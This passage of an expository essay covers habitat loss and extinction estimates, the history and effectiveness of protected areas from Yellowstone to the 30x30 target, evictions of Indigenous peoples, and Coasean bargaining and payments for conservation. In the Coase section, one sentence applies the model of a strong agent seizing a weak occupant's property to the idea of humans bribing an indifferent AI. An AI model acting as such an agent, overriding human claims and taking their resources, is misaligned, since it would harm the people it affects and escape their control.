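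Weight is a poor measure of displacement because large animals count for so much more than small ones. The loss of every Xerces blue butterfly would not noticeably change these figures even if they included insects.

### How clearing leads to extinction

Farming now takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land (land that is neither under ice nor barren). Most of this farmland is pasture or grows feed for livestock. *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* cites estimates that people have significantly altered about 75 per cent of the land surface, mainly through farming, cities and infrastructure.

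To estimate how many species such clearing will eliminate, ecologists often use the species-area relation. Larger areas hold more species, but doubling the area does not double the number. The usual formula is

S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants that ecologists fit to survey data. The constant c depends on the region and the kind of wildlife, while z sets how quickly the number of species rises with area. A common value for z, which comes largely from studies of islands, is 0.25.

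Suppose people clear 90 per cent of a forest. The share of species that remain is the new number divided by the old one, so c cancels out, leaving 0.1^0.25, or about 0.56. The forest eventually loses about 44 per cent of its species. This assumes that those species live nowhere else and cannot survive on the cleared land.

Species losses accelerate as more of the forest is cleared. Clearing the first half eliminates only about 16 per cent of the species, but going from 90 to 99 per cent cleared raises the loss from 44 to 68 per cent. The result is also sensitive to z. Clearing 90 per cent of the forest eliminates 29 per cent of the species if z is 0.15 and 55 per cent if z is 0.35.

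In 2011 the ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in Nature that the standard method of estimating extinctions from habitat loss always overestimates them. A surveyor can add a species to the list after finding one individual, but people exterminate a species only when they destroy the habitat of the last one, and that usually means destroying a much larger area than the surveyor had to search. Using maps of forest plots and the ranges of American songbirds, the two ecologists found that the method could overestimate losses by more than 160 per cent. They still regarded extinction from habitat loss as a real and growing threat.

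Henrique Pereira and colleagues replied in 2012 that the size of the error depends on the shape of the clearing. If people clear a forest from the edges inwards and leave one compact block, the remaining species are those a surveyor would find in a block of that size, which is what the formula estimates. If they clear a hole in the middle instead, the remaining forest surrounds the hole and usually contains more kinds of habitat, and so more species, than a compact block of the same area.

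He and Hubbell's method also counts only the species that disappear at once, while others may survive the clearing in populations too small to last. In 2013 Joel Rybicki and Ilkka Hanski simulated this process with large numbers of imaginary species. They found that He and Hubbell's approach predicted too few extinctions, that a z of about 0.1 predicted short-term losses well, and that a z of about 0.25 was better for the long term. With these values, the forest that has lost 90 per cent of its area would lose about 21 per cent of its species fairly soon and 44 per cent in the end. Even the standard formula predicted too few extinctions when less than about a fifth of the habitat remained, in scattered fragments.

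Real extinctions are harder to use as a test because hunting and clearing often happen together. In 1995 Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins compared the formula with the record of birds in the forests of eastern North America. Settlers had cleared much of this forest, and some of it has since grown back. At most 28 bird species lived only in that region, and four had died out, more than the formula predicted. But one of the four was the passenger pigeon, which people also hunted, so hunting may explain why the prediction was too low.

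## Land set aside for nature, 1872 to the 2030 target

The most direct way to stop people from clearing a habitat is to forbid it. Governments now count more than 18 per cent of the world's land as protected or conserved, so powerful societies do sometimes leave alone what they could easily take. That percentage doesn't measure how much they gave up, because protecting a glacier means giving up almost nothing, while protecting good farmland means giving up every harvest it would have yielded.

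A protected area is land or sea reserved by law or other effective means for the long-term conservation of nature. Rulers kept land from being farmed long before modern parks existed, but usually for their own use, as when Norman kings reserved English forests for hunting deer. Histories of modern reserves usually start with Yellowstone National Park, which the US Congress created in 1872 mainly for the benefit of visitors, as a "pleasuring-ground" for the people.

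### Who wanted Yellowstone

Congress had a precedent for Yellowstone in Yosemite Valley, which it had entrusted to California as a public park in 1864 after Senator John Conness assured his colleagues that the land was "for all public purposes worthless". The National Park Service's *Birth of a National Park* explains that Yellowstone was a bigger step because it would permanently close a huge area to settlement, when the established policy was to transfer public land to private owners.

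The Northern Pacific Railroad, which planned to build through Montana, had an interest in the park from the beginning. According to a National Park Service history, it backed the politician Nathaniel Langford in promoting an expedition to Yellowstone in 1870, then supported his lectures about the region. In 1871 it helped pay for the artist Thomas Moran to join an expedition led by the geologist Ferdinand Hayden, and the park's promoters displayed Moran's sketches in the Capitol. Time's *The Big Business Politics Behind the Formation of Yellowstone National Park* recounts that Henry Cooke, whose brother Jay was selling the railroad's bonds, joined Hayden in lobbying Congress.

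Jay Cooke expected tourists to buy tickets. He also wanted a reserve partly because it would lower his transaction costs. In October 1871 he wrote that squatters would soon claim the best sites, and that the railway could deal more easily with the government than with many individual owners.

Supporters of the Yellowstone bill told Congress that the park would cost nothing. The bill covered a tract of about 55 miles by 65. In a committee report reproduced by the news site Yellowstone Gate, they claimed that people could never settle more than fifty square miles of it, less than 2 per cent, so reserving the rest was "no pecuniary loss to the Government". They added that the winters were too severe for raising stock and that the volcanic mountains were unlikely to contain valuable minerals. Senator Lyman Trumbull pointed out that Congress could repeal the law if it got in anybody's way.

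In *National Parks: The American Experience* (1979), the historian Alfred Runte used such speeches to argue that Congress created parks only where it believed the land had no value for farming, mining or logging. Critics of this "worthless lands" thesis, including the historian Richard Sellars, replied that tourism was itself a commercial use, and that politicians may have called land worthless merely to win votes for a park they wanted anyway. Both points are fair, but neither refutes the main part of the thesis. If supporters had to call the land worthless to pass the bill, then enough members of Congress would have voted against a costly park to defeat it. And tourism, the most profitable use anyone could think of for Yellowstone, happened to be compatible with preservation because it needed the geysers intact.

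### The people in the park

People had been in Yellowstone for more than 11,000 years, according to the National Park Service's *History of Yellowstone National Park* (2024). The Tukudika, or Sheep Eaters, lived there, and many other tribes hunted in it or travelled through. When a member of the House asked whether the bill to create the park affected Indian land, Representative Henry Dawes answered that Indians could no more live there than on the precipitous sides of Yosemite Valley.

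*Celebrating Yellowstone's 1872 moment*, an essay on the park's founding, notes that the 1872 law did not mention treaty rights and that the Tukudika stayed for years after it passed. In 1877, bands of Nez Perce fleeing the army crossed the park and clashed with tourists. The superintendent, Philetus Norris, wanted visitors to feel safe, so he pressed neighbouring tribes to promise to stay out. By the early 1880s the remaining Tukudika had moved to reservations in Wyoming and Idaho. The Tukudika themselves were an obstacle to tourism, but the park also needed the land they lived on, so if that land was theirs, the government expropriated it for preservation.

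For its first two decades the park protected its animals poorly. Congress provided almost no money and no proper penalties. The army took over in 1886, but soldiers who caught a poacher could do little more than confiscate his equipment and expel him. In 1894, after a scout caught Edgar Howell killing some of the last wild bison in the country, Congress finally made poaching in the park a crime punishable by prison. By 1902 about two dozen bison were left in the park.

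### From 17 per cent to 30

Other countries copied the national park, and by the late twentieth century conservationists were setting targets for the share of the planet that governments should protect. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, agreed to conserve 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea by 2020. They came close to the figure for land, but coverage of the sea passed 10 per cent only in 2026. The target also required the reserves to be well managed and to represent different ecosystems. According to the final review, countries fully achieved none of the 20 targets set in 2010.

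In December 2022 the same countries adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. Its Target 3, known as 30x30, is to conserve at least 30 per cent of land and inland waters and 30 per cent of the sea by 2030. Governments may count both protected areas and "other effective area-based conservation measures", which are places that people manage in a way that conserves nature over the long term, even if they have another purpose. A sacred forest or the catchment of a reservoir can qualify as the second kind.

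Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, the official database, gives coverage for August 2026. The table compares this with the database's 2024 figures, from the *Protected Planet Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2025), and with estimates of the coverage that current national commitments would achieve.

| | 2024 | August 2026 | 2030, if governments keep their commitments | Target for 2030 |
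|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and inland waters | 17.6% | 18.45% | about 23% or 27% | 30% |
| Sea | 8.4% | 10.03% | about 12% | 30% |

If coverage of land kept growing at the pace of those two years, it would reach only about 20 per cent by the end of 2030. The 23 per cent estimate comes from a draft UN review that the Convention on Biological Diversity published in June 2026. The campaign coalition Together for the Ocean gives the higher estimate for land and the estimate for the sea in *protecting 30% of the planet by 2030 remains within reach* (2026).

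The total also depends on what people count. Neves (2026), in *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras*, reported on a study published in October 2026 that estimated that 26.8 per cent of land was already under some type of conservation. Cornwall (2026), in *We’re way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew*, reported that the researchers had found large areas missing from the official figures, including sacred sites and watershed reserves. If governments register these places, the world could come close to 30 per cent by 2030 with much less new protection than the official gap suggests. Registration would make the figures more accurate and perhaps make the places more legally secure, but it would not by itself save any habitat.

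Countries reviewed their progress in October 2026 at COP17, the Convention's conference in Yerevan, Armenia. They noted "with deep concern" that they would miss the 2030 targets unless they quickly stepped up action, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). They also adopted a list of priorities called the Yerevan Pathway, which includes more money for developing countries and cuts to harmful subsidies.

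Money was the main dispute in Yerevan. Developed countries had promised at least $20 billion a year for nature in poorer countries by 2025. Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030*, report that the recorded average for 2020 to 2023 was $4.4 billion. They also report that just 22 countries said they paid an average of $67 billion a year in subsidies that damage nature, while all the countries that reported spending on nature raised about $47 billion a year between them. Many governments are therefore reserving some land while paying people to damage other land. In Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* (2026), Cristina Eghenter of the conservation group WWF says that 30x30 "stole the spotlight" from targets that address the causes of the damage.

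### The high seas

The high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, make up more than 60 per cent of the ocean's surface, but protected and conserved areas cover only 1.66 per cent of them, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone*. Without conserving any of the high seas, countries would have to conserve more than three-quarters of their own waters to reach 30 per cent of the ocean.

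The High Seas Treaty, which came into force in January 2026, provides the first general procedure for creating reserves on the high seas. Its members can create a reserve by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus. But a member that objects on certain grounds can opt out, the reserve does not bind countries outside the treaty, and existing fisheries organisations keep their authority over fishing. Much of the high seas is expensive to fish, so many reserves there could cost little. Members will find it harder to close waters where their fleets make money.

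### High and far

If cheap land is easier to reserve, reserves should be concentrated on land that few people want. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff tested this in *High and Far* (2009) by comparing protected and unprotected land in each of 147 countries on elevation, slope, distance from roads and from cities, and suitability for farming. In a large majority of countries, the reserves were higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities. Within countries, the most strictly protected areas were even more biased towards such places.

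Conservationists sometimes call this the "rock and ice" problem. Because of it, a government that reserves 30 per cent of its land may give up much less than 30 per cent of the income that its land could produce. Area targets can make the problem worse, because the cheapest way for a government to reach a percentage is to reserve deserts and mountains. Target 3 is meant to prevent this by calling for "areas of particular importance for biodiversity", but the UN's draft review found that only 43 per cent of countries had addressed this part of it in their national targets.

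Some remote land deserves protection for its own sake. Mountains have many species found nowhere else, and wolves and bears need large areas with few people. A reserve that is pointless today may matter in fifty years, when a road reaches it, and governments can create it far more cheaply before the road arrives. Joppa and Pfaff measured where reserves were, not their value over a century.

### How much clearing reserves prevent

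The bias also makes reserves look more effective than they are. Suppose that loggers and farmers clear 2 per cent of a mountain reserve over ten years and 20 per cent of the unprotected land in the same country. The difference of 18 percentage points overstates how much forest the reserve saved, because most of the unprotected land is flat and near roads, and few people would have cleared the mountain anyway.

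Researchers correct for this by matching. They divide the land into small plots and pair each plot in a reserve with an unprotected plot that has a similar slope, elevation, soil and distance from roads. Then they compare how much forest people cleared in each group. If people cleared 6 per cent of the matched plots, the reserve prevented the loss of about 4 per cent of its forest, less than a quarter of what the simple comparison suggested.

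Kwaw Andam and colleagues applied this method to Costa Rica in 2008. They estimated that people would have cleared about 10 per cent of the protected forest between 1960 and 1997 if the government had not protected it. Methods that ignored location overestimated the effect by more than 65 per cent. In 2011 Joppa and Pfaff applied the approach to the same 147 countries as before and found that protection reduced clearing in about 75 per cent of them. Accounting for the type of land reduced the estimated effect by at least half in about 80 per cent of countries. Reserves prevented the most clearing on flatter land near roads and cities, where governments had created the fewest.

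Later studies differ on the size of the effect. Christopher Wolf and colleagues examined more than 18,000 reserves in 2021 and found that protection reduced the rate of deforestation by 41 per cent. In 2019, Jonas Geldmann and colleagues had studied 12,315 reserves, including many outside forests, using an index of human pressure that combined farming, population and night-time lights. On average, pressure had grown at least as fast in the reserves as on matched land, and in the tropics farmland had spread faster inside the reserves. But they also found that forest reserves did better than matched land, which is consistent with Wolf's result. Grassland is easier to plough than forest is to clear, and grassland reserves may need more guards than most governments pay for.

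Matching has two main weaknesses. It can account only for factors researchers have measured, so its results will be misleading if, for example, governments choose to protect places where local people already oppose logging. It can also miss leakage, which occurs when protecting one place moves damage to another. If loggers shut out of a reserve cut the forest next door instead, and that forest is used for comparison, the reserve seems to have saved more than it did.

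### Paper parks and reversals

Some reserves have official status but little real protection. A few governments told the Convention that they might reach 30 per cent "on paper" but lacked the staff, plans or oversight to make the protection effective. About 10 per cent of the ocean has some official designation, but only 3.5 per cent is effectively protected, according to Together for the Ocean's *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026). In 2018 Manuel Dureuil and colleagues looked at 727 marine protected areas in Europe and found commercial trawlers working in 59 per cent of them. Trawling was on average at least 1.4 times as intense inside the protected areas as outside.

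Governments can also weaken or remove the protection they have given to land. Researchers call it downgrading when a government allows more human activity in a reserve, downsizing when it shrinks the reserve, and degazettement when it abolishes it. In 2019 Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues counted 3,749 such changes in 73 countries since 1892. These changes removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Spain, and weakened the rules on another 1.7 million square kilometres. About 62 per cent of them were connected with industrial development, such as mining, oil and large-scale farming.

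Yosemite shows how a rise in the value of land can undo a reserve. Congress created a large national park around Yosemite Valley in 1890. In 1905 it removed more than 500 square miles, mainly because miners, loggers and ranchers wanted them. In 1913 it allowed San Francisco to dam and flood the park's Hetch Hetchy Valley for the city's water supply. Both decisions supported what Trumbull had told the Senate in 1872, that a park was easy to repeal.

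The area that lost protection entirely equals only about 2 per cent of the land protected today, so outright repeal is uncommon. The reversals matter more than their area suggests because they tend to happen where somebody wants the land, whereas a reserve that nobody wants to develop will last under almost any law.

### Evictions

Many governments followed Yellowstone's example by creating parks and removing the people who lived there. British officials moved the Maasai out of the Serengeti in 1959. In the 1990s and 2000s Botswana moved San people out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, until its High Court ruled in 2006 that the government had acted unlawfully. Nobody knows how many people conservation has displaced. Charles Geisler and Ragendra de Sousa estimated in 2001 that the number was between 900,000 and 14.4 million in Africa alone. The range is wide because they had to guess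 how many people had lived on the land before it became a reserve. Dan Brockington and James Igoe reviewed the published cases in 2006 and found that for many reserves nobody had recorded whether evictions had occurred.

Uganda offers the best case for strict reserves and a clear example of the harm they can do. In 1991 it turned the forests of Bwindi and Mgahinga into national parks and expelled the Batwa, who had lived there by hunting and gathering. Guards and tourist money helped the region's mountain gorillas recover, and by 2018 there were more than 1,000 across Uganda, Rwanda and Congo. The Batwa became landless labourers. In 2021 Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled that they had not received adequate compensation.

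The need for the evictions is often doubtful. Kenya said it expelled the Ogiek, a hunting and honey-gathering people, from the Mau Forest to conserve it. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights rejected this justification, finding that the main causes of damage were settlement by other people and logging that the government had permitted. The government had removed people with little political power while letting more powerful people use the forest.

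### Valuable land and Indigenous control

The worthless-lands thesis has important exceptions. The coast redwoods of northern California were valuable timber by the 1960s, and Congress spent hundreds of millions of dollars buying out lumber companies to create Redwood National Park in 1968 and enlarge it in 1978. However, loggers had already cut most of the land added in 1978. In 2023 about 59 per cent of voters in Ecuador chose to stop drilling in an oilfield in Yasuní National Park, although the state oil company warned that this would cost $13.8 billion over 20 years. The government closed the first well a year later and said that closing the rest would take at least five years.

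In Canada, the Haida won protection for land that others wanted to log. They blockaded a logging road on Lyell Island in 1985, and the police arrested 72 of them. The federal and provincial governments then agreed to protect the southern part of the Haida Gwaii archipelago and paid compensation to the logging companies. The Haida and the Canadian government have managed the protected area together since 1993.

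Indigenous control also appears to protect forest in the Brazilian Amazon, even on land that ranchers and loggers want. In 2013 Christoph Nolte and colleagues used statistical matching to compare types of reserve, and found Indigenous lands particularly effective where the pressure to clear forest was high. In 2020 Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi compared forest just inside and just outside the borders of Indigenous territories, before and after the government finished legally recognising them. Clearing fell only in territories with full property rights. It seems that residents could protect the forest only once they had a title they could use to call in the state against intruders.

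Recognition could also bring the 30x30 target much closer. Counting the lands of Indigenous peoples and local communities could have raised land coverage from 17.6 to 31.2 per cent in 2024, according to Mongabay's *Glimmers of promise for 30x30 goal* (2024), but only if those people agreed. In the draft UN review, only a third of countries had national targets that addressed the rights of these groups in protected areas.

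### What made reserves last

Governments have mostly created reserves where the land was cheap, where somebody expected to profit from leaving it intact, or where people who cared about it could hurt the government politically for failing to protect it. Payments to landholders and rising incomes can also make reserves more likely, but neither was needed at Yellowstone, where the land seemed worthless and a railway wanted passengers.

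Those conditions do not guarantee that a reserve will last, because land that is cheap in one century may be valuable in the next. Reserves have survived rises in land value when their defenders were powerful enough to make a reversal politically difficult. In the 1950s the US government planned a dam at Echo Park, in Dinosaur National Monument on the border of Utah and Colorado. Conservationists who remembered Hetch Hetchy campaigned against it, and Congress dropped the dam in 1956. The same law authorised a dam at Glen Canyon, which had few defenders and was not in a park.

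New York State made reversal harder by changing its constitution. Merchants and city officials in the 1880s feared that logging in the Adirondack Mountains would dry up the rivers that fed the Erie Canal. Much of the land was also cheap, because loggers had stripped it and stopped paying their taxes. In 1894 voters approved a clause that the state's forest land there "shall be forever kept as wild forest lands". Two successive legislatures and then the voters must approve any change to the clause. They have allowed exceptions for ski trails and a motorway, but the ban on selling the land or cutting its timber is still in force.

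## Bargaining over side effects, from Coase in 1960

A reserve protects land by forbidding people to clear it, but people can also protect land by making a deal with whoever would damage it. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase explained when such deals should work and why they often fail. He was writing about businesses whose smoke, noise or straying animals harm the neighbours. These harms are side effects of useful work, so his argument fits incidental displacement better than deliberate expropriation.

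Most economists at the time followed Arthur Pigou and wanted to tax the owner of a smoky factory, make him pay for the damage or keep the factory out of residential districts. Coase thought they overlooked the harm these measures would do to the owner. "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A," he wrote, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. Sparing the fox's burrow, for example, would cost the builder £5,000. The historian of economics Steven Medema suggests in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020) that this argument may be the most controversial part of the article. Few people would say that a good lock harms a burglar, so the argument is harder to accept for theft than for straying cattle.

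Coase also measured harm by what people would pay to avoid it. When a factory's waste kills the fish in a stream, he asks whether the fish are worth more or less than the goods the factory makes. He counts only the fish's value to people, not what the fish lose by dying.

### The rancher and the farmer

Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle wander onto a neighbouring farm and trample the crops. One steer destroys a ton of crops a year, two destroy three tons, three destroy six and four destroy ten. Crops sell for $1 a ton, so adding a third steer costs the farmer another $3.

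Suppose that the third steer would earn the rancher $2 after his other costs. If he is liable for trampled crops, he will give it up, because he would owe $3 in damages. If he is not liable, he will still give it up, because the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of it and the rancher will accept anything over $2. If the steer would earn him $4, he will keep it under either rule. The rule therefore affects which of them pays but not how many cattle the rancher keeps.

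Sometimes the best deal is for the victim to move. In another of Coase's examples, the farmer makes $2 from a piece of land on which the cattle do $3 of damage, and the rancher is liable. The rancher can pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted, and both will be better off.

All this assumes that transaction costs are zero, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". He thought these costs prevented many worthwhile deals, so the law's first allocation of rights affected how people used the land. He thought government regulation might work better, especially when smoke affected many people, but that regulation was also costly and it was sometimes best to do nothing. His point about the first allocation matters most for parties that cannot bargain at all, such as the fox, because whoever holds the right at the start will keep it.

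### The Coase theorem

Coase did not set out to prove a theorem, and according to Medema the bargaining argument took up only 14 of his article's 44 pages. The economist George Stigler named the argument the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Stigler had been at a gathering in Chicago where Coase defended the idea against some of the best-known economists in the country. He later recalled that the evening began with twenty votes against Coase and ended with none. Nobody actually voted, but Coase agreed the story captured the mood.

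Economists have stated the theorem in dozens of ways. Medema separates two claims in it, both of which assume that bargaining costs nothing:

- Efficiency: people will bargain their way to an efficient use of resources, whoever holds the rights at the start.
- Invariance: they will arrive at the same use of resources, whoever holds the rights at the start.

Here, a use of resources is efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Invariance is the more surprising claim and needs stronger assumptions. One of these, in Medema's version, is that a lack of wealth does not limit how people express the value they place on things.

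### When the weaker party cannot pay

That assumption fails when one party is very poor. Suppose an agent would gain 30 by building on an occupied site instead of the next best one. The occupant would lose everything and would demand 1,000 to leave, but owns only 5.

If the occupant holds the right to the site, the agent will offer up to 30 for it. The occupant refuses, and the agent builds elsewhere. If the agent holds the right, it will want at least 30 to stay away. The occupant can offer only 5, so the agent builds and the occupant loses its home.

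Both results are efficient, because in the first the agent could not compensate the occupant for leaving, and in the second the occupant could not compensate the agent for moving. But the results are opposites, so invariance fails even though bargaining costs nothing and both sides behave rationally. A planner who compared what each side would pay for the site would value the occupant's whole life there at 5 and give the site to the agent.

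Borrowing can sometimes solve this. As Medema explains, a party bargaining over money can borrow against what it stands to gain. If the occupant could earn 40 from the site, a lender might advance the 30 needed to save it. But most of the 1,000 is what staying alive and at home is worth to the occupant, and that brings in no money to repay a loan.

People who are not poor also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. Experiments on this "endowment effect" have produced varying results, and economists disagree about its size. The occupant's poverty explains the gap between 5 and 1,000 without any such effect.

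### When the agent can take the payment

So far the agent has respected the occupant's ownership of the 5. But an agent strong enough to ignore the occupant's claim to the site may also be strong enough to take the occupant's money. The agent would then gain 35 by taking the money and building, and the occupant would have nothing to offer that the agent couldn't take.

Greater wealth does not necessarily help the occupant. Suppose the occupant owns 100 and seizing it would cost the agent 10 in fighting and damage. The agent would gain 120 by seizing the money and building (100, less 10, plus 30 from building), so it would refuse even the occupant's entire fortune. If seizure cost 40, seizing and building would bring only 90, and the two could agree on a payment between 90 and 100.

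In general, the occupant can buy its safety only if it owns at least 30 and seizing its property would cost the agent at least 30. Owning more than 30 does not improve the occupant's chances, because the agent could also steal anything extra it could offer. The same conditions apply to the suggestion that humans could bribe an indifferent AI.

Coase took the ownership of money for granted, as most of his readers could. The economist Jack Hirshleifer contrasted Coase's theorem, that people never pass up a deal that benefits both sides, with what he called "Machiavelli's Theorem", that they never pass up a chance to exploit someone else. Medema reports that Hirshleifer considered both "partial truths".

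### Other obstacles to a deal

Some victims cannot negotiate because they have no language. A fox cannot name a price, understand an offer, or promise to leave the builder's chickens alone.

The stronger agent may be unable to make a credible promise. If it accepts a payment to leave a wood standing, it can still cut the trees down the following year, and a weak victim has no court to complain to. Paying in yearly instalments reduces this risk, since the agent loses the next instalment if it cuts the trees. But the payments must then continue for as long as anyone wants the wood, and the agent can still destroy it by cutting it down once.

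A large group of victims can fail to pay for an end to the harm even when they have plenty of money between them. Suppose that a factory could stop polluting a river for £20,000, and that each of 1,000 households downstream would pay £50 for clean water, or £50,000 in total. Each household gets the clean water whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to let the others pay, and they may raise too little. Defenders of the theorem reply that free riding is itself a transaction cost, which the theorem assumes away, but the river may still stay polluted.

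People not yet born may be the largest group of victims, and they cannot pay for anything. According to Medema, defenders of the theorem have answered that if everyone's rights were fully specified, nobody could change them without paying full compensation. For future generations, someone living now would have to hold those rights and refuse bad offers on their behalf, so the proposal relies more on a guardian than on a market.

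Each side can also exaggerate its stake, because the other does not know how much a builder values a site or how much an occupant would hate to move. The political economists Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page proved that bargaining cannot be fully efficient when the parties have such private information, and that the best available result favours whoever holds the right at the start. Under their assumptions, pollution will be too high if polluters hold the right and too low if the victims do.

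Finally, payments can reward threats, as with the landowner who plans unneeded car parks. In 1964 Stanislaw Wellisz joked that Coase had created "magnificent business prospects" for anyone who could annoy other people enough. Coase had noticed that the rancher might buy extra cattle just to be paid more to get rid of them, but he thought this would affect only the negotiations, not the final size of the herd.

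The rancher's trick does lasting damage if the payer never learns how many cattle he really wanted. Chemical plants in Russia later used a similar trick. They produced two powerful greenhouse gases as waste and could earn tradable credits under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, by destroying them. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that the plants generated more waste gas than ever before once they could earn credits for the extra gas.

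### Paying on behalf of wildlife

Conservationists already pay on behalf of animals in some places where avoiding the harm costs little. In California's Central Valley, where farmers have drained most of the wetlands, many rice growers flood their fields after the harvest to rot the straw. Since 2014 the Nature Conservancy has paid some of them to keep the fields flooded for a few more weeks while migrating shorebirds pass through. Farmers submit bids, and the charity chooses those that offer good habitat at a low price, which discourages farmers from exaggerating their costs. Renting a field for a month is also far cheaper than buying it.

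The best test of paying people not to clear forest is a randomised trial in western Uganda, which Seema Jayachandran and colleagues published in 2017. It covered 121 villages where private landowners had been rapidly cutting down forest, some of it used by chimpanzees. The researchers chose 60 villages at random, and for two years a local conservation charity offered their forest owners about $28 a year for each hectare left uncleared. Owners who joined had to enrol all their forest, so that they could not be paid for one part while clearing another, and the charity's staff made spot checks.

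The researchers then used satellite images to measure tree cover in all 121 villages. It fell by 4.2 per cent in the villages with the offer and by 9.1 per cent in the others. The researchers found no sign that people had cleared nearby forest instead. Only about a third of the eligible owners joined, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than the difference between the two groups of villages.

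This is stronger evidence than the matching studies of reserves provide, because the offer went to villages chosen at random. It does not show that two years of payments saved the forest permanently. The researchers assumed that owners would start clearing again afterwards, so they counted the carbon emissions as delayed, not prevented. They valued the delay at 2.4 times the cost of the programme.

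Other payment schemes have had less effect. In the Bolivian Andes, a charity randomly chose some of 129 communities and offered farmers there incentives to protect forest. Emma Wiik and colleagues reported in 2019 that after five years deforestation was no lower in those communities than in the others, though there may have been a small effect where many people had joined. The Ugandan rule that owners had to enrol all their forest may have helped, since people who can choose what to enrol have good reason to pick land they never meant to clear.

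National governments can also receive payments. Norway agreed in 2009 to pay Guyana up to $250 million to keep its deforestation low. Anand Roopsind and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the agreement reduced tree cover loss by 35 per cent between 2010 and 2015, and found that losses rose again when the payments stopped.

### The Tropical Forest Forever Facility

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched in November 2025, is meant to keep payments from running out. Governments and private investors would lend it money, which it would invest in financial markets. Each year, after paying its lenders, it would give the remaining profit to tropical countries that keep deforestation low. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* (2026), at least 20 per cent of the payments must go to Indigenous peoples and local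 communities.

The fund aims to pay about $4 billion a year for more than a billion hectares of forest, or roughly $4 a hectare. This is a seventh of what the Ugandan landowners received and far less than a cattle ranch or a palm-oil plantation can earn. But under the design that Brazil published in 2025, every hectare cleared cancels the payment on at least 100 others, so clearing it costs the country at least $400. Like the farmer's $3, this loss becomes part of the cost of doing the damage. Here, though, the government loses the money while a rancher gets the land, so the penalty can work only where the government can and will control its ranchers.

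Fundraising has been slow. The original plan was for $125 billion, but Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) reports that the fund's backers are now seeking $50 billion for a first stage. If $125 billion can pay out $4 billion a year, $50 billion would pay out only about $1.6 billion a year at the same rate.

The immediate target is to raise $10 billion from governments and charities by the end of 2026. On 15 November, Canada promised up to C$560 million over four years, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney announces Canada’s landmark contribution* (2026). Three days later, Norway's climate minister gave the total as about $8.4 billion in a written answer quoted in Energi og Klima's *Milliarder til verdens regnskoger*.

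That total is less secure than it looks. Norway has offered a loan of up to $3 billion, but only if the fund reaches $10 billion by the end of the year. It also won't provide more than a fifth of the money, so it would lend at most $2 billion of the first $10 billion. The Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment included the loan in the total it gave in June, so the November figure probably includes it too. If so, other lenders and donors have promised only about $5.4 billion of the $8 billion they would need to provide. Norway's parliament must also approve the loan, and Amland (2026), in *Norwegian government heads for a risky parliamentary showdown on TFFF*, reported that all the opposition parties were against it.

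Some environmental campaigners oppose the fund altogether. Global Forest Coalition's *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026) calls it a "false solution" because it relies on private investors and on the debt of poorer countries. The debt is a real weakness because the fund pays lenders before forest countries, so a bad year in the markets could stop the forest payments even if countries were protecting their forests as well as before.

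A payer of any kind protects only what the payer values. Chimpanzees and rainforests have rich admirers, but the Fresno kangaroo rat has few.

### Property rights for animals

In the worked example, the occupant kept its home without paying when it held the right to the site. This suggests giving rights to the weak instead of raising money for them. Hadley bases wild animals' claims to their habitat on their basic needs and proposes that a human guardian exercise their property right for them. A landowner who wanted to clear the habitat would first have to negotiate with the guardian.

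The fox's guardian could refuse to let the builder bury the burrow. The builder would then use the plot next door. If there were no other plot, the guardian might agree to sell and use the money to buy better habitat nearby, provided the fox could survive the move. Both sides could gain from that. A reserve that banned all building would rule out the deal, which is one advantage of a property right over a reserve.

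However, the guardian would have to guess the price, because nobody can ask the fox whether it would take a larger wood in exchange for its burrow. A guardian who guesses too low will sell the fox's home for something the fox does not want. If the law prevents this by forbidding guardians to sell, the property right becomes a ban on building after all.

Territories also overlap. The plot that holds the fox's burrow may also hold rabbits, which would do better without the fox, and thousands of smaller animals. Separate guardians might spend years negotiating with one another. As a partial answer, the legal scholar Karen Bradshaw suggests in *Wildlife as Property Owners* (2020) that trusts could hold land for all the wildlife living on it. Trustees would then deal with one owner, but would still have to decide whether to favour the fox or the rabbits.

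Animals with property rights would still hold their land by human permission, because people would create the rights, choose the guardians and run the courts. Hume could have objected that the animals' position would therefore change little. But permission written into property law is harder to withdraw than a landowner's goodwill, because a builder who wanted to withdraw it would have to persuade a legislature.

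### Rivers and forests with guardians

Several countries have given legal rights to rivers and forests. The idea owes much to *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a 1972 article in which the American law professor Christopher Stone argued that natural objects should be able to sue through guardians, as children and companies sue through other people. Under his proposal, a court would have to consider the injury to the river itself, and any compensation would have to benefit the river. In Coase's treatment of the polluted stream, by contrast, the fish matter only for their value to people.

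Stone hurried the article into print because the US Supreme Court was considering whether the Sierra Club, an environmental group, could sue to stop Disney from building a ski resort in California's Mineral King valley. The Court rejected the suit because the club had not shown that its own members would suffer. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, citing Stone, and argued that the valley should be able to sue in its own name. Disney never built the resort, and Congress added the valley to Sequoia National Park in 1978.

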